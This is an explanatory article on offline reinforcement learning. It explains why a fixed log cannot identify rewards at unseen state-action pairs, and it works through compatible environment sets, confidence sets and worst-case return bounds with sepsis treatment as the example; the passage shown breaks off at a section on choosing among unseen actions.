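# Environments that fit the same log: worst-case planning in offline reinforcement learning

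## What does offline reinforcement learning try to do with a log?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning for sequences of decisions, where each choice affects which choices come up next. In most of its algorithms, the program learns by trying something, usually in a game or a simulator, and adjusting to the outcome. In offline reinforcement learning, which older papers call batch reinforcement learning, the program receives a fixed log of decisions made by people or other programs, along with what followed each decision. It has to produce a rule for future decisions from that log alone.

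People use offline reinforcement learning where experiments are dangerous or expensive and nobody can build a faithful simulator. Jiang and Xie (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, mention adaptive clinical trials, recommendation systems and online education, all of which have people in the environment. Hospitals and websites routinely produce logs, so the data often already exist.

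### States, actions and the logging policy

A common example is the treatment of sepsis, life-threatening organ failure triggered by an infection. Every few hours, doctors decide how much intravenous fluid to give and how much vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure. Liu, Greenstein and colleagues (2021), in *Offline reinforcement learning with uncertainty for treatment strategies in sepsis*, divided the records of 21,189 intensive-care stays into four-hour windows, which gave 335,703 recorded steps.

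A *state* s describes the patient's situation at the moment of decision. Liu and colleagues sorted patients into 200 groups by their measurements and recent treatment, and each group is one state. An *action* a is an available choice, here one of 30 combinations of fluid volume and vasopressor dose. After the action, the patient moves to another state s′. This move is a *transition*, and its probability is P(s′ | s, a). A *reward* r is the number assigned to the step as its score. In the simplest version of the sepsis problem, the reward is +1 for discharge, −1 for death and 0 for everything in between.

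A *policy* π is a rule that gives an action, or a set of probabilities over actions, for each state. A *Markov decision process* (MDP) consists of states, actions, transition probabilities, rewards and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the next state and the reward are assumed to depend only on the present state and action. Liu and colleagues concede that this assumption does not hold exactly in their data, because one group can include patients who differ in how ill they are.

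The aim is a policy with a high *discounted return*, the expected value of

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

so that a reward t steps ahead counts γᵗ times as much as a reward now. From here on, rewards lie between 0 and 1. The restriction costs nothing, since one can add 1 to every sepsis reward (including those of the empty steps after discharge or death) and halve the result without changing the ranking of policies. The largest possible return is then 1 + γ + γ² + …, which equals 1/(1−γ). The usual name for this quantity is V_max. It is 10 when γ = 0.9 and 100 when γ = 0.99.

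The *logging policy*, or behaviour policy, is the rule that produced the actions in the log. For the hospital, it is the combined habits of many doctors, which nobody wrote down. *From Static Policies to Adaptive Priors in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Ni, Jain and colleagues, 2026) states the standard problem with an unknown logging policy that can depend on the whole history of the case. The *covered pairs*, written K, are the state-action pairs that the logging policy visits with positive probability. All other pairs are unseen.

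With 200 states and 30 actions, the sepsis problem has 6,000 state-action pairs. The log averages about 56 records per pair, but they are spread very unevenly. Doctors hardly ever give vasopressors to a patient who does not currently meet the criteria for sepsis, and some combinations never occur. If no patient in a given state received a vasopressor, the log contains no information about the drug's effect there.

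The difficulty remains even in an MDP with one state and two actions, both of which lead back to that state. The logging policy always takes the known action, which is worth 0.5 per step. The unseen action is worth a fixed amount u per step, anywhere from 0 to 1, but the logging policy never takes it, so the log is the same whatever u is. With γ = 0.9, always taking the known action returns 0.5/(1−0.9) = 5, while always taking the unseen action returns 10u, which can be anywhere from 0 to 10.

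### How a wrong guess survives

A program that can act can test an unseen action by taking it and observing the reward. An offline program cannot, and the log has no data with which to check the value it assigns to an unseen state-action pair. Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018) describe the clinical version of this problem in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*. Ideally, one would try a new policy on many patients and average the outcomes, but one cannot experiment on patients like that.

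One might expect such errors to fall on both sides and do limited harm. The trouble is that ordinary value-learning methods select for the errors on the high side. Q-learning, the classic example, keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the return from taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible afterwards. For each logged step, from s by action a to s′ with reward r, it moves Q(s, a) towards the target

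r + γ · max over a′ of Q(s′, a′).

The log supplies s, a, r and s′, but not a′, which ranges over every action available in s′, including any that no one ever took there. The maximum selects the largest value estimate among these actions, and the final policy likewise chooses the action with the largest estimate.

In the one-state example, suppose the table of estimates starts with 8 for the unseen action. No record updates that entry, so it stays at 8. The records of the known action move its estimate towards 0.5 + 0.9 × 8 = 7.7, where it settles. The program then always picks the unseen action. If u is really 0.2, this earns 2, whereas the known action would have earned 5. The estimate for the known action is also wrong, even after thousands of accurate records, because no policy in that environment earns more than 5. The program would pick the unseen action for any starting value above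 5 and the known action for any starting value below 5, so its choice of treatment depends on an arbitrary number.

*Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* (Fujimoto, Meger and Precup, 2018) proves the general result that Q-learning on a fixed log converges to the optimal values of a different MDP, where every state-action pair missing from the log ends the episode and gives a reward equal to that pair's starting value. A programmer could use a remedy called pessimism and start the table at zero, which in effect assumes the worst about unseen actions.

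In larger problems, a neural network replaces the table. It is fitted to the logged pairs but also outputs a value for every other pair. According to *Continuous Doubly Constrained Batch Reinforcement Learning* (2021), even if the errors in these estimates average zero, the maximum estimate is too high on average, by Jensen's inequality. For example, suppose two actions are both worth 5, and each estimate is independently 4 or 6 with equal chance. The larger estimate is 6 three times out of four, so the maximum averages 5.5. Errors also spread from one state's estimates to another's. In *Stabilizing Off-Policy Q-Learning via Bootstrapping Error Reduction*, Kumar, Tucker and colleagues (2019) bound the error at each round by that round's fresh error plus γ times the largest expected error at the next state. If every round adds a fresh error of e, the bound approaches e/(1−γ), which is 10e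 when γ = 0.9.

Online, the same overestimates can help a program explore. It tries the unfamiliar actions it has overrated, and the new data correct its estimates. Fujimoto and colleagues make this point and then test what happens without the correction. In one experiment they trained two copies of DDPG, then a leading algorithm for continuous control, on a simulated one-legged robot. Both copies learned at the same time from the same stored data, but only one of them acted to collect it. The copy that never acted did markedly worse in every trial, and its value estimates diverged. Since the data and the algorithm were identical, a poor dataset cannot explain the gap.

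Kumar and colleagues trained another standard algorithm on expert data for a simulated running robot. It earned negative returns while estimating enormous positive values, and more expert data did not help. Both experiments used algorithms with no protection against the problem, so they are weak evidence about later methods that have some. The underlying tendency persists, however. *Penalizing Infeasible Actions and Reward Scaling in Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data* (2025) reports that logged actions averaged about 0.6 to 0.8 of the maximum permitted size, while the actions with the highest learned value were almost always at the edge of the permitted range, outside the region that the data span.

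The clinical evidence is suggestive but harder to interpret. Gottesman and colleagues found that policies learned from sepsis records tended to recommend minimal treatment for the sickest patients. Nearly all such patients had received aggressive treatment, and many had died. The records contained no comparable patients who went untreated, so the learned policies favored an option that doctors rarely or never used over options with known bad results. Liu and colleagues also saw a bias against treatment in their own work, but they attribute it to grouping very ill patients with healthier ones in a single state. The healthier patients get less treatment and do better, and the algorithm attributes their better outcomes to the lighter treatment. Both problems could occur in the same data, but they need different fixes. Describing patients in more detail addresses the grouping problem, but filling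 the gap in the records requires data on untreated patients who were just as sick, or an assumption about how they would fare.

### Too few records and no records

Two sorts of ignorance are mixed together in any real log, and only one of them yields to a longer log. The first is sampling error. Let the known action now pay 0 or 1 on the toss of a fair coin, so that it is still worth 0.5 per step. The learner has to estimate this from n tosses. Hoeffding's inequality, which Jiang and Xie take as their starting point, guarantees that with probability at least 1 − δ the observed average lies within √(ln(2/δ)/(2n)) of the truth. A hundred times as many records cut the error to a tenth. For δ = 0.05:

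| Steps in the log | Error in the known action's reward, at most | Possible reward of the unseen action |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.14 | 0 to 1 |
| 10,000 | 0.014 | 0 to 1 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0014 | 0 to 1 |

The right-hand column shows the effect of missing coverage. Its range stays the same as the log grows because every new record from the same logging policy is of the known action. A log from a different source, such as a hospital with different practices, could narrow the range immediately.

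Thin coverage falls between the two columns. If the doctors take an action once in a thousand visits to a state, then 10,000 visits give about ten records of it, and the error bound is still 0.43. This is sampling error, so a longer log will reduce it. But when an action is missing from a finite log, we can't tell whether the doctors never take it or only rarely do. An action taken once in a thousand visits has a 37% chance of not appearing in 1,000 visits. If an action is absent from n visits, its probability may be zero or anything up to roughly 3/n, at the usual 95% confidence. The set K therefore depends on the logging policy, and we can identify it only imperfectly from a log of any fixed length.

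*Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* (Jin, Yang and Wang, 2020) makes a related distinction between sources of the gap between a learned policy and the best one. Part of the gap comes from spurious correlation, where the learner chooses an action with two lucky records because it looks better than one with thousands of ordinary records. A suitable penalty on actions with few records removes this part. Another part, intrinsic uncertainty, arises because the data may not cover what the best policy would do, and the paper shows that no algorithm can eliminate it. This split differs from the two columns above because intrinsic uncertainty also includes sampling error along the best policy's path, which shrinks with more data.

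Medical statisticians call the coverage requirement positivity. It means they can study a treatment regime only through patients whose treatment followed it. The review *Causal inference using observational intensive care unit data* describes a sepsis analysis of 3,855 patients in which the effective sample size for the learned regime was a few dozen. A simple calculation gives a similar number. If a policy agrees with the doctors on 70% of decisions, independently each time, it matches a full history of 13 decisions with probability 0.7¹³, or just under 1%. That leaves about 37 of the 3,855 patients. According to the review, adding patients helps only if some of them received the regime being studied.

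In an MDP, though, the log only has to cover state-action pairs, not whole histories. Jiang and Xie illustrate this with one state and two actions, where the logging policy picks each action half the time. The number of distinct action sequences doubles with every step, but they all pass through the same state, so a moderate log of single steps is enough to evaluate any policy. They measure coverage by the *coverage coefficient* C_π, the largest ratio between how often policy π visits a pair and how often the data contain that pair. For one representative method, the bound on the error in π's estimated return grows in proportion to √(C_π/n), so a policy with C_π = 10 needs ten times the data of a policy with C_π = 1 for the same guarantee. If π uses any unseen pair, C_π is infinite and the bound gives no guarantee for any n. In the example where the logging policy always takes the known action,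 a policy that does the same has C_π = 1, while a policy that takes the unseen action one time in a hundred has C_π = ∞.

The survey *Physical AI* (2026) states that outcomes outside the data "require additional assumptions or new evidence". By definition, an offline learner cannot collect new evidence. It has a log, and Ni and colleagues observe that many possible MDPs agree with the log and differ elsewhere. In the one-state example, these MDPs differ in a single number, u. In the sepsis problem, each unseen pair has an unknown reward and unknown probabilities over 202 next states (the 200 patient groups plus discharge and death).

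## Which environments would have produced the same log?

Let M* be the true MDP, the one that produced the log. P*(s′ | s, a) is its probability of moving to s′ after action a in state s, and R*(r | s, a) is its probability of paying reward r there. The *compatible set* M(K) contains every MDP with the same states, actions, discount factor and distribution of starting states for which

P(s′ | s, a) = P*(s′ | s, a) and R(r | s, a) = R*(r | s, a) for every pair (s, a) in K.

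At a state-action pair outside K, an environment in the set can have any probabilities over next states and any rewards between 0 and 1. Choices at different unseen pairs don't restrict each other, so the set includes every combination. In the sepsis problem, each unseen pair adds 201 free probabilities (the 202nd is fixed because they sum to 1) and a free average reward.

The definition uses the exact P* and R* on the covered pairs, but a learner can only estimate them from a finite log. M(K) is therefore the set of environments that would still fit an infinitely long log, which would have no sampling error.

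### The probability of a log

Suppose a log records one patient's stay as s₀, a₀, r₀, s₁, a₁, r₁ and so on. Let ρ(s₀) be the probability of the starting state, and let β(aₜ | hₜ) be the probability that the logging policy chooses aₜ after the history hₜ, which runs up to and includes sₜ. In an MDP with transitions P and rewards R, the probability of this log is

ρ(s₀) × the product over all steps t of β(aₜ | hₜ) · R(rₜ | sₜ, aₜ) · P(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ).

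If every pair in the log is covered, the products for M* and any other member M of the compatible set agree factor by factor, because ρ and β are the same in both, and R and P agree on covered pairs by definition.

That leaves logs that contain an unseen pair. Let t be the first step at which one occurs. Up to and including the choice of aₜ, the product contains only ρ, β and the rewards and transitions of covered pairs, so this part of the log has the same probability in M and M*. That probability is zero in M* because the logging policy never takes an unseen pair, so the whole log is impossible in both. The rewards and transitions of unseen pairs therefore never enter the probability of a log that can occur. The probability of a log of many patients is a product of such probabilities, so it is also the same in M and M*.

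Environments that give every possible log the same probability are *observationally equivalent*. The MDPs equivalent to M* are exactly the members of M(K). If an MDP differs from M* at a covered pair, the logging policy reaches that pair with positive probability, so a long enough log will show the difference in how often each outcome follows the pair.

The proof holds β fixed while the environment varies. That is reasonable if the doctors' habits came from custom or a written protocol. But if they avoid a drug because they know it kills patients in a certain state, its absence from the log is evidence about the drug. Anyone willing to assume the doctors are competent can use that evidence, but the log would be the same if the doctors had never heard of the drug.

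A learning algorithm's output depends only on the log and perhaps some random numbers, so if two environments give the same distribution of logs, the algorithm has the same distribution of outputs in both. Suppose a test is used to decide which of two members of M(K) produced the log, and it picks the first with probability p when the first is correct. It also picks the first with probability p when the second is correct, so it is then right with probability 1 − p. Either p or 1 − p is at most one half, however many records the log contains, so no test has a better worst case than a coin toss.

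Lower bounds for sampling error use a related argument, but with MDPs that produce similar rather than identical logs. Jin and colleagues construct two such MDPs with different best first actions, and show that a learner who finds the best policy has in effect tested which MDP is the true one. For any fixed pair of this kind, enough data will eventually distinguish the two.

### Two environments with opposite best actions

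The one-state example already contains such a pair. Taking the unseen action is a mistake if its reward per step, u, is 0.2, and the best choice if u is 0.8. A cautious learner could at least stay with the known action and be sure of a return of 5.

Wagenmaker and Pacchiano (2022), in *Leveraging Offline Data in Online Reinforcement Learning*, give an example where the gap in the log lies in a state that any good policy will sometimes enter. There are three states and three actions. Each episode has two decisions, and the rewards simply add up. The sizes of some rewards and probabilities depend on a small number ε, set here to 0.01. The two MDPs, M₁ and M₂, differ only in the rewards of two pairs:

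| State and action | Reward | What happens next | In the log? |
|---|---|---|---|
| s₀, a₁ | 1 | s₁ with probability 0.9, s₂ with probability 0.1 | Yes |
| s₀, a₂ | 0 | s₁ | Yes |
| s₀, a₃ | 0 | s₂ | Yes |
| s₁, a₁ | 0.56 | End | Yes |
| s₁, a₂ or a₃ | 0.5 | End | Yes |
| s₂, a₁ | 0.5 in M₁, 0 in M₂ | End | Never |
| s₂, a₂ | 0 in M₁, 0.5 in M₂ | End | Never |
| s₂, a₃ | 0 | End | Yes |

The logging policy takes each of the three actions with equal probability in s₀ and s₁ but always takes a₃ in s₂. Every log therefore has the same probability in M₁ as in M₂.

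In both MDPs the best policy takes a₁ in s₀ and s₁. In s₂ it takes a₁ in M₁ and a₂ in M₂, for a total return of 1 + 0.9 × 0.56 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 1.554. Suppose a learner's policy takes a₁ in s₂ with probability q and a₂ otherwise. It loses 0.05 × (1 − q) in M₁ and 0.05 × q in M₂, so it loses at least 0.025 in one of them. Copying the logged action in s₂ loses 0.05 in both. Avoiding s₂ requires taking a₂ in s₀, which loses almost 1. Wagenmaker and Pacchiano prove a slightly weaker bound, 3√ε/16 or about 0.019 here, for every algorithm that returns a policy without further exploration.

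In this example, the log is most informative where little is at stake. If rewards are noisy, telling 0.56 from 0.5 in s₁ takes on the order of 1/ε² samples, which a long log provides. The difference in s₂ is about eight times as large. Someone able to act could discover it in a few trials by taking a₃ and then a₁, but no amount of logged data would reveal it.

*When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* (2026) applies the same technique to imitation learning, where a learner tries to match an expert from a log of the expert's behavior. Its two MDPs differ in which of two actions is good at a single state, and even with infinite data the learner cannot guarantee an error below 1/4. The theorem covers only algorithms that derive a policy from a given class of value functions, so it is narrower than the product argument above.

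A learner can find the best policy even when several environments fit the same log. Wagenmaker and Pacchiano distinguish finding a near-best policy from verifying that it is near-best. Suppose one action beats all the others by 3ε and the log contains only that action. A cautious algorithm stays with that action, which is the best policy. But to guarantee that this policy is within ε of the best, with error probability δ, an algorithm would need on the order of (1/ε²) · log(1/δ) new samples of every other action.

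In their example, the logged action's average reward is 1, so the result holds only if another action could average more. If we know that rewards cannot exceed 1, the log is enough to show that no action is better. This exception is narrow, because if the known action in the one-state example averaged 0.99, M(K) would still contain environments where the unseen action was better.

### When the log is finite

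In a deterministic environment, a single record of a state-action pair fixes its reward and next state. Fonteneau, Murphy and colleagues study this case in *Towards Min Max Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*. They describe the environment by two functions, f for the next state and ρ for the reward. They call a pair of functions a "compatible environment" if it reproduces every logged next state and reward exactly and respects a limit on how sharply f and ρ can change between nearby states. They need such a limit because their states are points in a continuous space, and a log of n steps would otherwise fix the functions at no more than n points and leave them free everywhere else.

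When outcomes are random, requiring that a model could have produced the log excludes almost no models. Suppose the log has ten records of one state-action pair, and the patient improved in seven of them. A model with improvement probability q gives that sequence a probability of q⁷(1 − q)³, which is zero only if q is 0 or 1, so every other value of q could have produced the log.

Requiring models to match the observed frequency exactly can exclude the true MDP, and this becomes more likely as the log grows. If the true probability of improvement is 0.7, ten records contain exactly seven improvements only 27% of the time, and a thousand records contain exactly 700 less than 3% of the time.

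A *confidence set* contains every model within a certain margin of the estimates. The margin is wide enough that the set contains the true MDP with a stated probability 1 − δ. A common measure of closeness is the *total-variation distance* between two distributions p and q over next states, which is half the sum of |p(s′) − q(s′)| over all s′. It is 0 if the distributions are the same and 1 if they have no outcome in common.

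To build the set, take each state-action pair, count its records n and compute the observed frequencies of the next states. An inequality due to Weissman and co-workers, which *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (2026) uses for this purpose, limits how far these frequencies stray from the truth. With m possible next states, the probability that the total-variation distance is d or more is at most

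(2ᵐ − 2) · e^(−2nd²).

This has to hold for all pairs at once. It also has to hold for every possible value of n, because the number of times a pair appears can depend on earlier outcomes. The paper deals with that dependence by imagining an endless stack of outcomes for each pair, drawn in advance, from which each visit reveals the next one. Earlier events can affect when a visit happens but not what lies next in the stack. With S states, A actions and N logged steps, each combination of pair and count gets an equal share of the allowed error, δ/(S·A·N). Setting the bound equal to this share and solving for d gives the radius

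d = √( ln((2ᵐ − 2) · S · A · N / δ) / (2n) ).

If n = 0, the radius is 1, so the ball contains every distribution, whatever its center. An MDP belongs to the confidence set if its transition distribution at every state-action pair lies within that pair's ball. Hoeffding's inequality similarly gives an interval for each average reward, with a separate allowance for error.

Applied to the sepsis log, with δ = 0.05 for the transitions, the formula gives these radii:

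| Records of the pair | Radius with 202 possible next states | Radius with 3 possible next states |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 56 | 1 | 0.48 |
| 1,000 | 0.29 | 0.11 |
| 10,000 | 0.09 | 0.04 |

The sepsis log averages 56 records per pair, for which the formula gives a radius of 1.21. No two distributions are more than 1 apart, so the ball excludes nothing. A pair needs 83 records before its ball rules out any distribution. Most of the radius comes from the term 2ᵐ, which grows with the number of next states. *Reinforcement Learning in a Birth and Death Process* (2023) studies systems where at most three next states can follow any pair, so 2ᵐ − 2 is only 6. If doctors could rule out most of the 202 next states in advance, the same records would give a much smaller ball.

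As the log grows, the balls at covered pairs shrink towards the true probabilities, while those at unseen pairs keep a radius of 1. The confidence set therefore shrinks towards M(K) as its limit.

Other constructions divide the margin differently among state-action pairs. *Policy Gradient Algorithms for Robust MDPs with Non-Rectangular Uncertainty Sets* (2023) describes a set of all models whose log-likelihood, the logarithm of the probability they give the log, is within a fixed amount of the best model's. In the example with ten records, q = 0.5 falls short of the best model by 0.8 and q = 0.1 by 10.3, so a threshold of 2 keeps q = 0.5 and excludes q = 0.1. The threshold applies to the whole log, so a model that fits badly at one pair has to fit better at others. *Pessimistic Model-based Offline Reinforcement Learning under Partial Coverage* (2021) instead limits each model's total-variation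 distance from the best-fitting model, averaged over the logged steps. That average gives little weight to rarely logged pairs and none to unseen ones.

Some authors object to building these sets as confidence regions. Petrik and Russell (2019), in *Beyond Confidence Regions*, argue that the usual inequalities produce overly conservative policies, and that a planner can have the same guarantee on its return with a set that is not a confidence region. Guo, Shao and Geng (2022), in *Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Pessimism-Modulated Dynamics Belief*, explain why. If the set contains the true MDP with probability 1 − δ, a policy's lowest return over the set is a valid lower bound with at least that probability. But the bound also holds when the true MDP is outside the set, if the policy's return there is no lower than this minimum, so the real chance of failure can be much smaller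 than δ. These objections concern the margin at logged pairs. Without prior knowledge about the pairs that have no records, a tighter margin would not narrow the range of environments there.

### Other names for the set

Work on robust planning usually calls such a set an "uncertainty set" or "ambiguity set". *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (Ni, Derman and colleagues, 2026) defines the uncertainty set as the plausible models that agree with the data on its support, meaning the pairs that occur in the log at least once. This support can be smaller than K, because a rare action may be missing by chance. The set then includes some models that a longer log would rule out.

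A Bayesian gets a similar set by starting with a prior, a probability distribution over MDPs chosen before seeing the data. They multiply each MDP's prior probability by the probability that it would produce the log, then rescale to get the posterior. Ni and colleagues use the posterior's support, roughly the environments it does not rule out, as an uncertainty set. When outcomes are random, a finite log rules out very little, so the support is at first almost as large as the prior's. As the log grows, the posterior concentrates on the members of M(K) that the prior allowed.

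The log doesn't change the relative weights of the environments in M(K), because they all give it the same probability. If the prior gave equal weight to u = 0.2 and u = 0.8, the posterior still does after a million records of the known action. A planner can average over these weights, but at the unseen pairs they come entirely from the prior. Guo and colleagues point out that a robust planner selects part of the support for its set and treats all the selected environments alike.

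Researchers often approximate the posterior by training several models on the same data and checking where their predictions differ. Ni and colleagues did this with two slot-machine arms. All the logged data came from one arm, which paid out half the time. The models' predictions for that arm were close together, while their predictions for the other arm differed by roughly ten times as much. Since the log contained no data on the other arm, the size of that difference reflects how the models were initialized and how they extrapolate.

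### Changed environments and hidden causes

The definition of M(K) assumes that the policy will run in the same fixed environment that produced the log. Much of the work on robust MDPs drops this assumption. In *Reinforcement Learning under Model Mismatch* (2017), an adversarial "nature" may choose new transition probabilities in future runs. In *Online Robust Reinforcement Learning with Model Uncertainty* (2021), the probabilities may differ at every time step, as long as they stay within a given set. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026), a set of lecture notes, begins with fixed probabilities that are consistent with a historical dataset and treats the time-varying case separately.

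The difference matters most at covered pairs. In the one-state example, the known action has an average reward of 0.5 in every environment in M(K). If the environment can change after logging, that average might be 0.4 next year, and more records from last year would not rule that out. Someone has to decide how much change to allow for, because it can't be estimated from the old log.

Hidden confounding also affects covered pairs, even when nothing changes. It arises when doctors base treatment on something that affects the outcome but is missing from the log. Suppose half the patients in one state are frail, which the doctors see but do not record. They give a drug to 90% of the frail patients and 10% of the others. With the drug, 40% of the frail patients and 80% of the others recover. Without it, 30% and 70% do, so the drug helps both groups. Yet in the log, 44% of treated patients recover,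 against 66% of untreated patients, because most of the treated patients were frail. More data would only bring the estimates closer to these rates. Treating everyone would lead to 60% recovering, compared with 50% if no one were treated.

The product formula fails here because frailty affects both the doctor's choice and the patient's next state. The sum over frail and other patients no longer separates into one factor for the logging policy and another for the transition. *Confounding-Robust Policy Evaluation in Infinite-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (Kallus and Zhou, 2020) therefore gives a range for a policy's value instead of a single estimate. It assumes a limit Γ on how far the hidden factor can shift the odds of an action, where Γ = 1 means no confounding. In the example, the odds of treatment are 9 to 1 for a frail patient and 1 to 1 for the whole group, so Γ would have to be at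 least 9.

For a given Γ, Kallus and Zhou define the lowest and highest values of a policy over all MDPs that match the observed frequencies, and they prove that every value in between is also possible. They also assume that earlier actions do not affect the hidden factor, which would be true of frailty that treatment cannot change. They warn that without this assumption, one might have to be "infinitely conservative". From here on, we assume that the state includes everything that influenced both the logged choices and their outcomes, and that the environment stays the same after logging.

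## How bad can an action be that was never logged?

In the one-state example, the return of a policy that always takes the unseen action can be anything from 0 to V_max. Most policies take unseen pairs only some of the time, and their returns are uncertain only to that extent. The *exit time* τ of a policy is the first step, counting from 0, at which it takes an unseen pair, or infinity if it never does.

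### The range of returns

Suppose the same policy π runs in two members of M(K). Up to its exit, it takes only covered pairs, so the states, actions and rewards have the same probabilities in both environments. The distribution of τ is therefore the same too, and so is the expected discounted reward before the exit. Call that reward B. From step τ on, each reward lies between 0 and 1, so the rest of the run is worth between 0 and γ^τ/(1−γ). In every compatible environment, then,

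B ≤ return of π ≤ B + E[γ^τ]/(1−γ),

where γ^τ counts as 0 if τ is infinite.

A deterministic stationary policy, which always takes the same action in the same state, can reach both ends of this range. If every unseen state-action pair gives reward c and leads back to the same state, the policy repeats its first unseen action forever, and its return is B + c · E[γ^τ]/(1−γ). Setting c = 0 gives the lower end, c = 1 gives the upper end, and values of c in between give every other return in the range. The width of the range is therefore exactly E[γ^τ]/(1−γ).

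With γ = 0.95, V_max is 20. Suppose a policy has a 10% chance of taking its first unseen action at step 3 and otherwise never takes one. Then E[γ^τ] = 0.1 × 0.95³ = 0.0857, and the width is 1.71 out of 20. The same 10% chance would give a width of 2 at step 0 and 0.43 at step 30. If the policy has a 1% chance of leaving the data at each step, it stays within the data for 99 steps on average, but the width is still 3.36 because discounting gives early exits the most weight.

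A stochastic policy may leave the loop by choosing a different action next time. In the one-state example with γ = 0.9, suppose the policy chooses with equal probability at each step between the known action, with reward 0.5, and the unseen one, with reward u. Its return is 5 × (0.5 + u), which ranges from 2.5 to 7.5, a width of 5. The formula gives 9.09, so here it is only an upper bound. The formula is exact again if unseen pairs can lead to an absorbing state, which the policy can never leave and which gives the same reward for every action. Any state with no covered pairs can be that absorbing state.

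In *MOReL*, Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues (2020) use the same argument to analyze a planning method that adds such an absorbing state. They call τ the hitting time of the unknown pairs. Their bound has an extra factor of 2 because their rewards run from −R_max to R_max. It also contains terms for errors in the estimated transitions and starting states. These terms shrink to zero as the log grows, but the term with E[γ^τ] remains.

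They also give a looser bound based on the share of discounted time that a policy spends in unseen pairs. This share, divided by 1−γ, is at least E[γ^τ] and can be much larger. For a policy that takes an unseen action forever with γ = 0.95, E[γ^τ] is 1, but the looser bound on it is 20. The width would then be 400 in a problem where no return exceeds 20. Yin and Wang (2021), in *Towards Instance-Optimal Offline Reinforcement Learning with Pessimism*, object to bounds of this order for that reason. The share of time also has the drawback of depending on where the unseen pairs lead. We can in principle work out the distribution of τ from a long enough log, because it doesn't depend on where those pairs lead.

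Even when the best policy spends little time in unseen pairs, a learned policy can also lose more than the rewards from that time. Kidambi and colleagues construct a chain of states that the best policy crosses once, mostly through unseen pairs, to reach a covered state that gives a reward of 1 per step from then on. With γ = 0.99, the chain is about 46 steps long, and a learner that doesn't know which action leads forward will hardly ever get through. Some episodes start at the beginning of the chain and the rest at its end. If the best policy spends 0.1% of its discounted time in unseen pairs, the rewards from that time total at most 0.1. But by Kidambi and colleagues' lower bound, any policy learned from the log loses at least 0.54, because it misses the rewards that come afterwards.

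Yin and Wang work with episodes of H steps and no discounting, so E[γ^τ]/(1−γ) becomes the expected number of steps from the exit to the end of the episode. They assume nothing about the logging policy, and their example is a clumsy doctor who gives every patient the same treatment. As the log grows, their algorithm's loss against the best policy falls to at most the best policy's expected number of steps after exit. This number is between 0 and H, and is 0 if the data cover the best policy. The actual loss can be smaller, since the best policy may not earn the full reward of 1 at each of those steps.

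### Manski's bounds for a single decision

When there is only one decision, the range reduces to one that statisticians have used for decades. Suppose a hospital considers a new treatment rule. For 80% of patients, the rule chooses a treatment that similar patients have received, and 70% of them recover, which contributes 0.56 to the overall recovery rate. For the other 20%, it chooses a treatment that no similar patient has received. Their recovery rate could be anything from 0 to 1, so the overall rate lies between 0.56 and 0.76.

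These are called Manski bounds, after the economist Charles Manski, or no-assumption bounds. *Off-policy evaluation beyond overlap* (Khan, Saveski and Ugander, 2024) writes a policy's value as the sum of a part the data identify and a part they do not. If all outcomes lie between ℓ and u, replacing each unknown average with ℓ gives the lower bound, and replacing each with u gives the upper bound. The width is therefore (u − ℓ) times the probability that the policy takes an unseen action. With outcomes between 0 and 1, this equals E[γ^τ]/(1−γ) when γ = 0 and only the first step counts.

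The bounds can show whether a new rule is better than the current one. If 50% of patients recover under the current rule, the new rule is better in every compatible environment. If 60% recover, we can't tell which is better. *Predictive Performance Comparison of Decision Policies Under Confounding* (2024) applies the bounds to such comparisons when outcomes are available only for cases that the existing policy selected. The unknown term lies between 0 and the share of cases that the new policy would select but the old one did not, so the range is narrow when the two policies mostly agree.

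The range widens quickly with repeated decisions. If a policy has a 20% chance of taking an unseen action at each of 13 steps, it has a 94.5% chance of taking at least one by the last step. On average, 9.2 steps fall at or after the first unseen action, so the policy's expected total reward is uncertain by up to 9.2 out of 13, or 71% of the full range, compared with 20% for a single decision.

The ends of the interval also have sampling error. *Counterfactual Evaluation of Peer-Review Assignment Policies* (2023) estimates how well other ways of assigning reviewers to papers would work. It produces two estimates, one with the missing outcomes set to the lowest possible score and one with them set to the highest. It then uses a method from Imbens and Manski to widen the interval at both ends by a margin proportional to 1/√N, where N is the sample size. More data shrink these margins, but the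 gap between the two estimates remains.

Manski's bounds can also apply where every treatment appears in the data. Suppose 60% of patients took a drug, and we make no assumption about why. We don't know how the other 40% would have done with it, so the recovery rate if everyone took it has a range of width 0.4. The rate if no one took it has a range of width 0.6, so the range for the drug's effect has width 1 and always includes zero. Assuming no hidden confounding removes this uncertainty at covered pairs. *DOLCE* (2025) describes another way to avoid wide bounds, by evaluating only policies that stay within the logged actions. That can be sensible, but it doesn't evaluate the original policy.

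One might hope that a clever estimator would do better than the whole interval suggests. Li, Munos and Szepesvári (2014), in *On Minimax Optimal Offline Policy Evaluation*, prove a limit for the case of a single decision. Let B now be a set of actions and π(B) the probability that the policy to be evaluated takes one of them. Compare two environments that differ only in the average reward of the actions in B, which is 0 in one and 1 in the other. The policy's true values differ by π(B). If the log contains no action from B, any estimator has the same average output in both, so its average is off by at least π(B)/2 in one of them. The mean squared error is therefore at least

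¼ · π(B)² · (probability that n records contain no action from B).

If the logging policy never takes an action in B, that probability is 1 for every n. Any estimate of the value of a policy that takes such actions 20% of the time then has a typical error of at least 0.1 in the worst case. This is half the width of the interval, so no estimate of the unknown part has a better worst-case guarantee than the midpoint.

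The limit matters even when the logging policy takes every action sometimes. With 10,000 actions and 100 records, there is at least a 37% chance that the log contains none of the 100 actions that the logging policy takes least often. For a policy that takes only those actions, the root-mean-square error is at least 0.30 in the worst case.

### Choosing among several unseen actions

Choosing a good policy is a separate problem from evaluating one. Suppose there is one state, with k unseen actions and a known action that gives a reward of 0. Let Mᵢ be the environment where unseen action i gives a reward of 1 per step and all other actions give 0. All k environments belong to M(K), and the best return in each is V_max.

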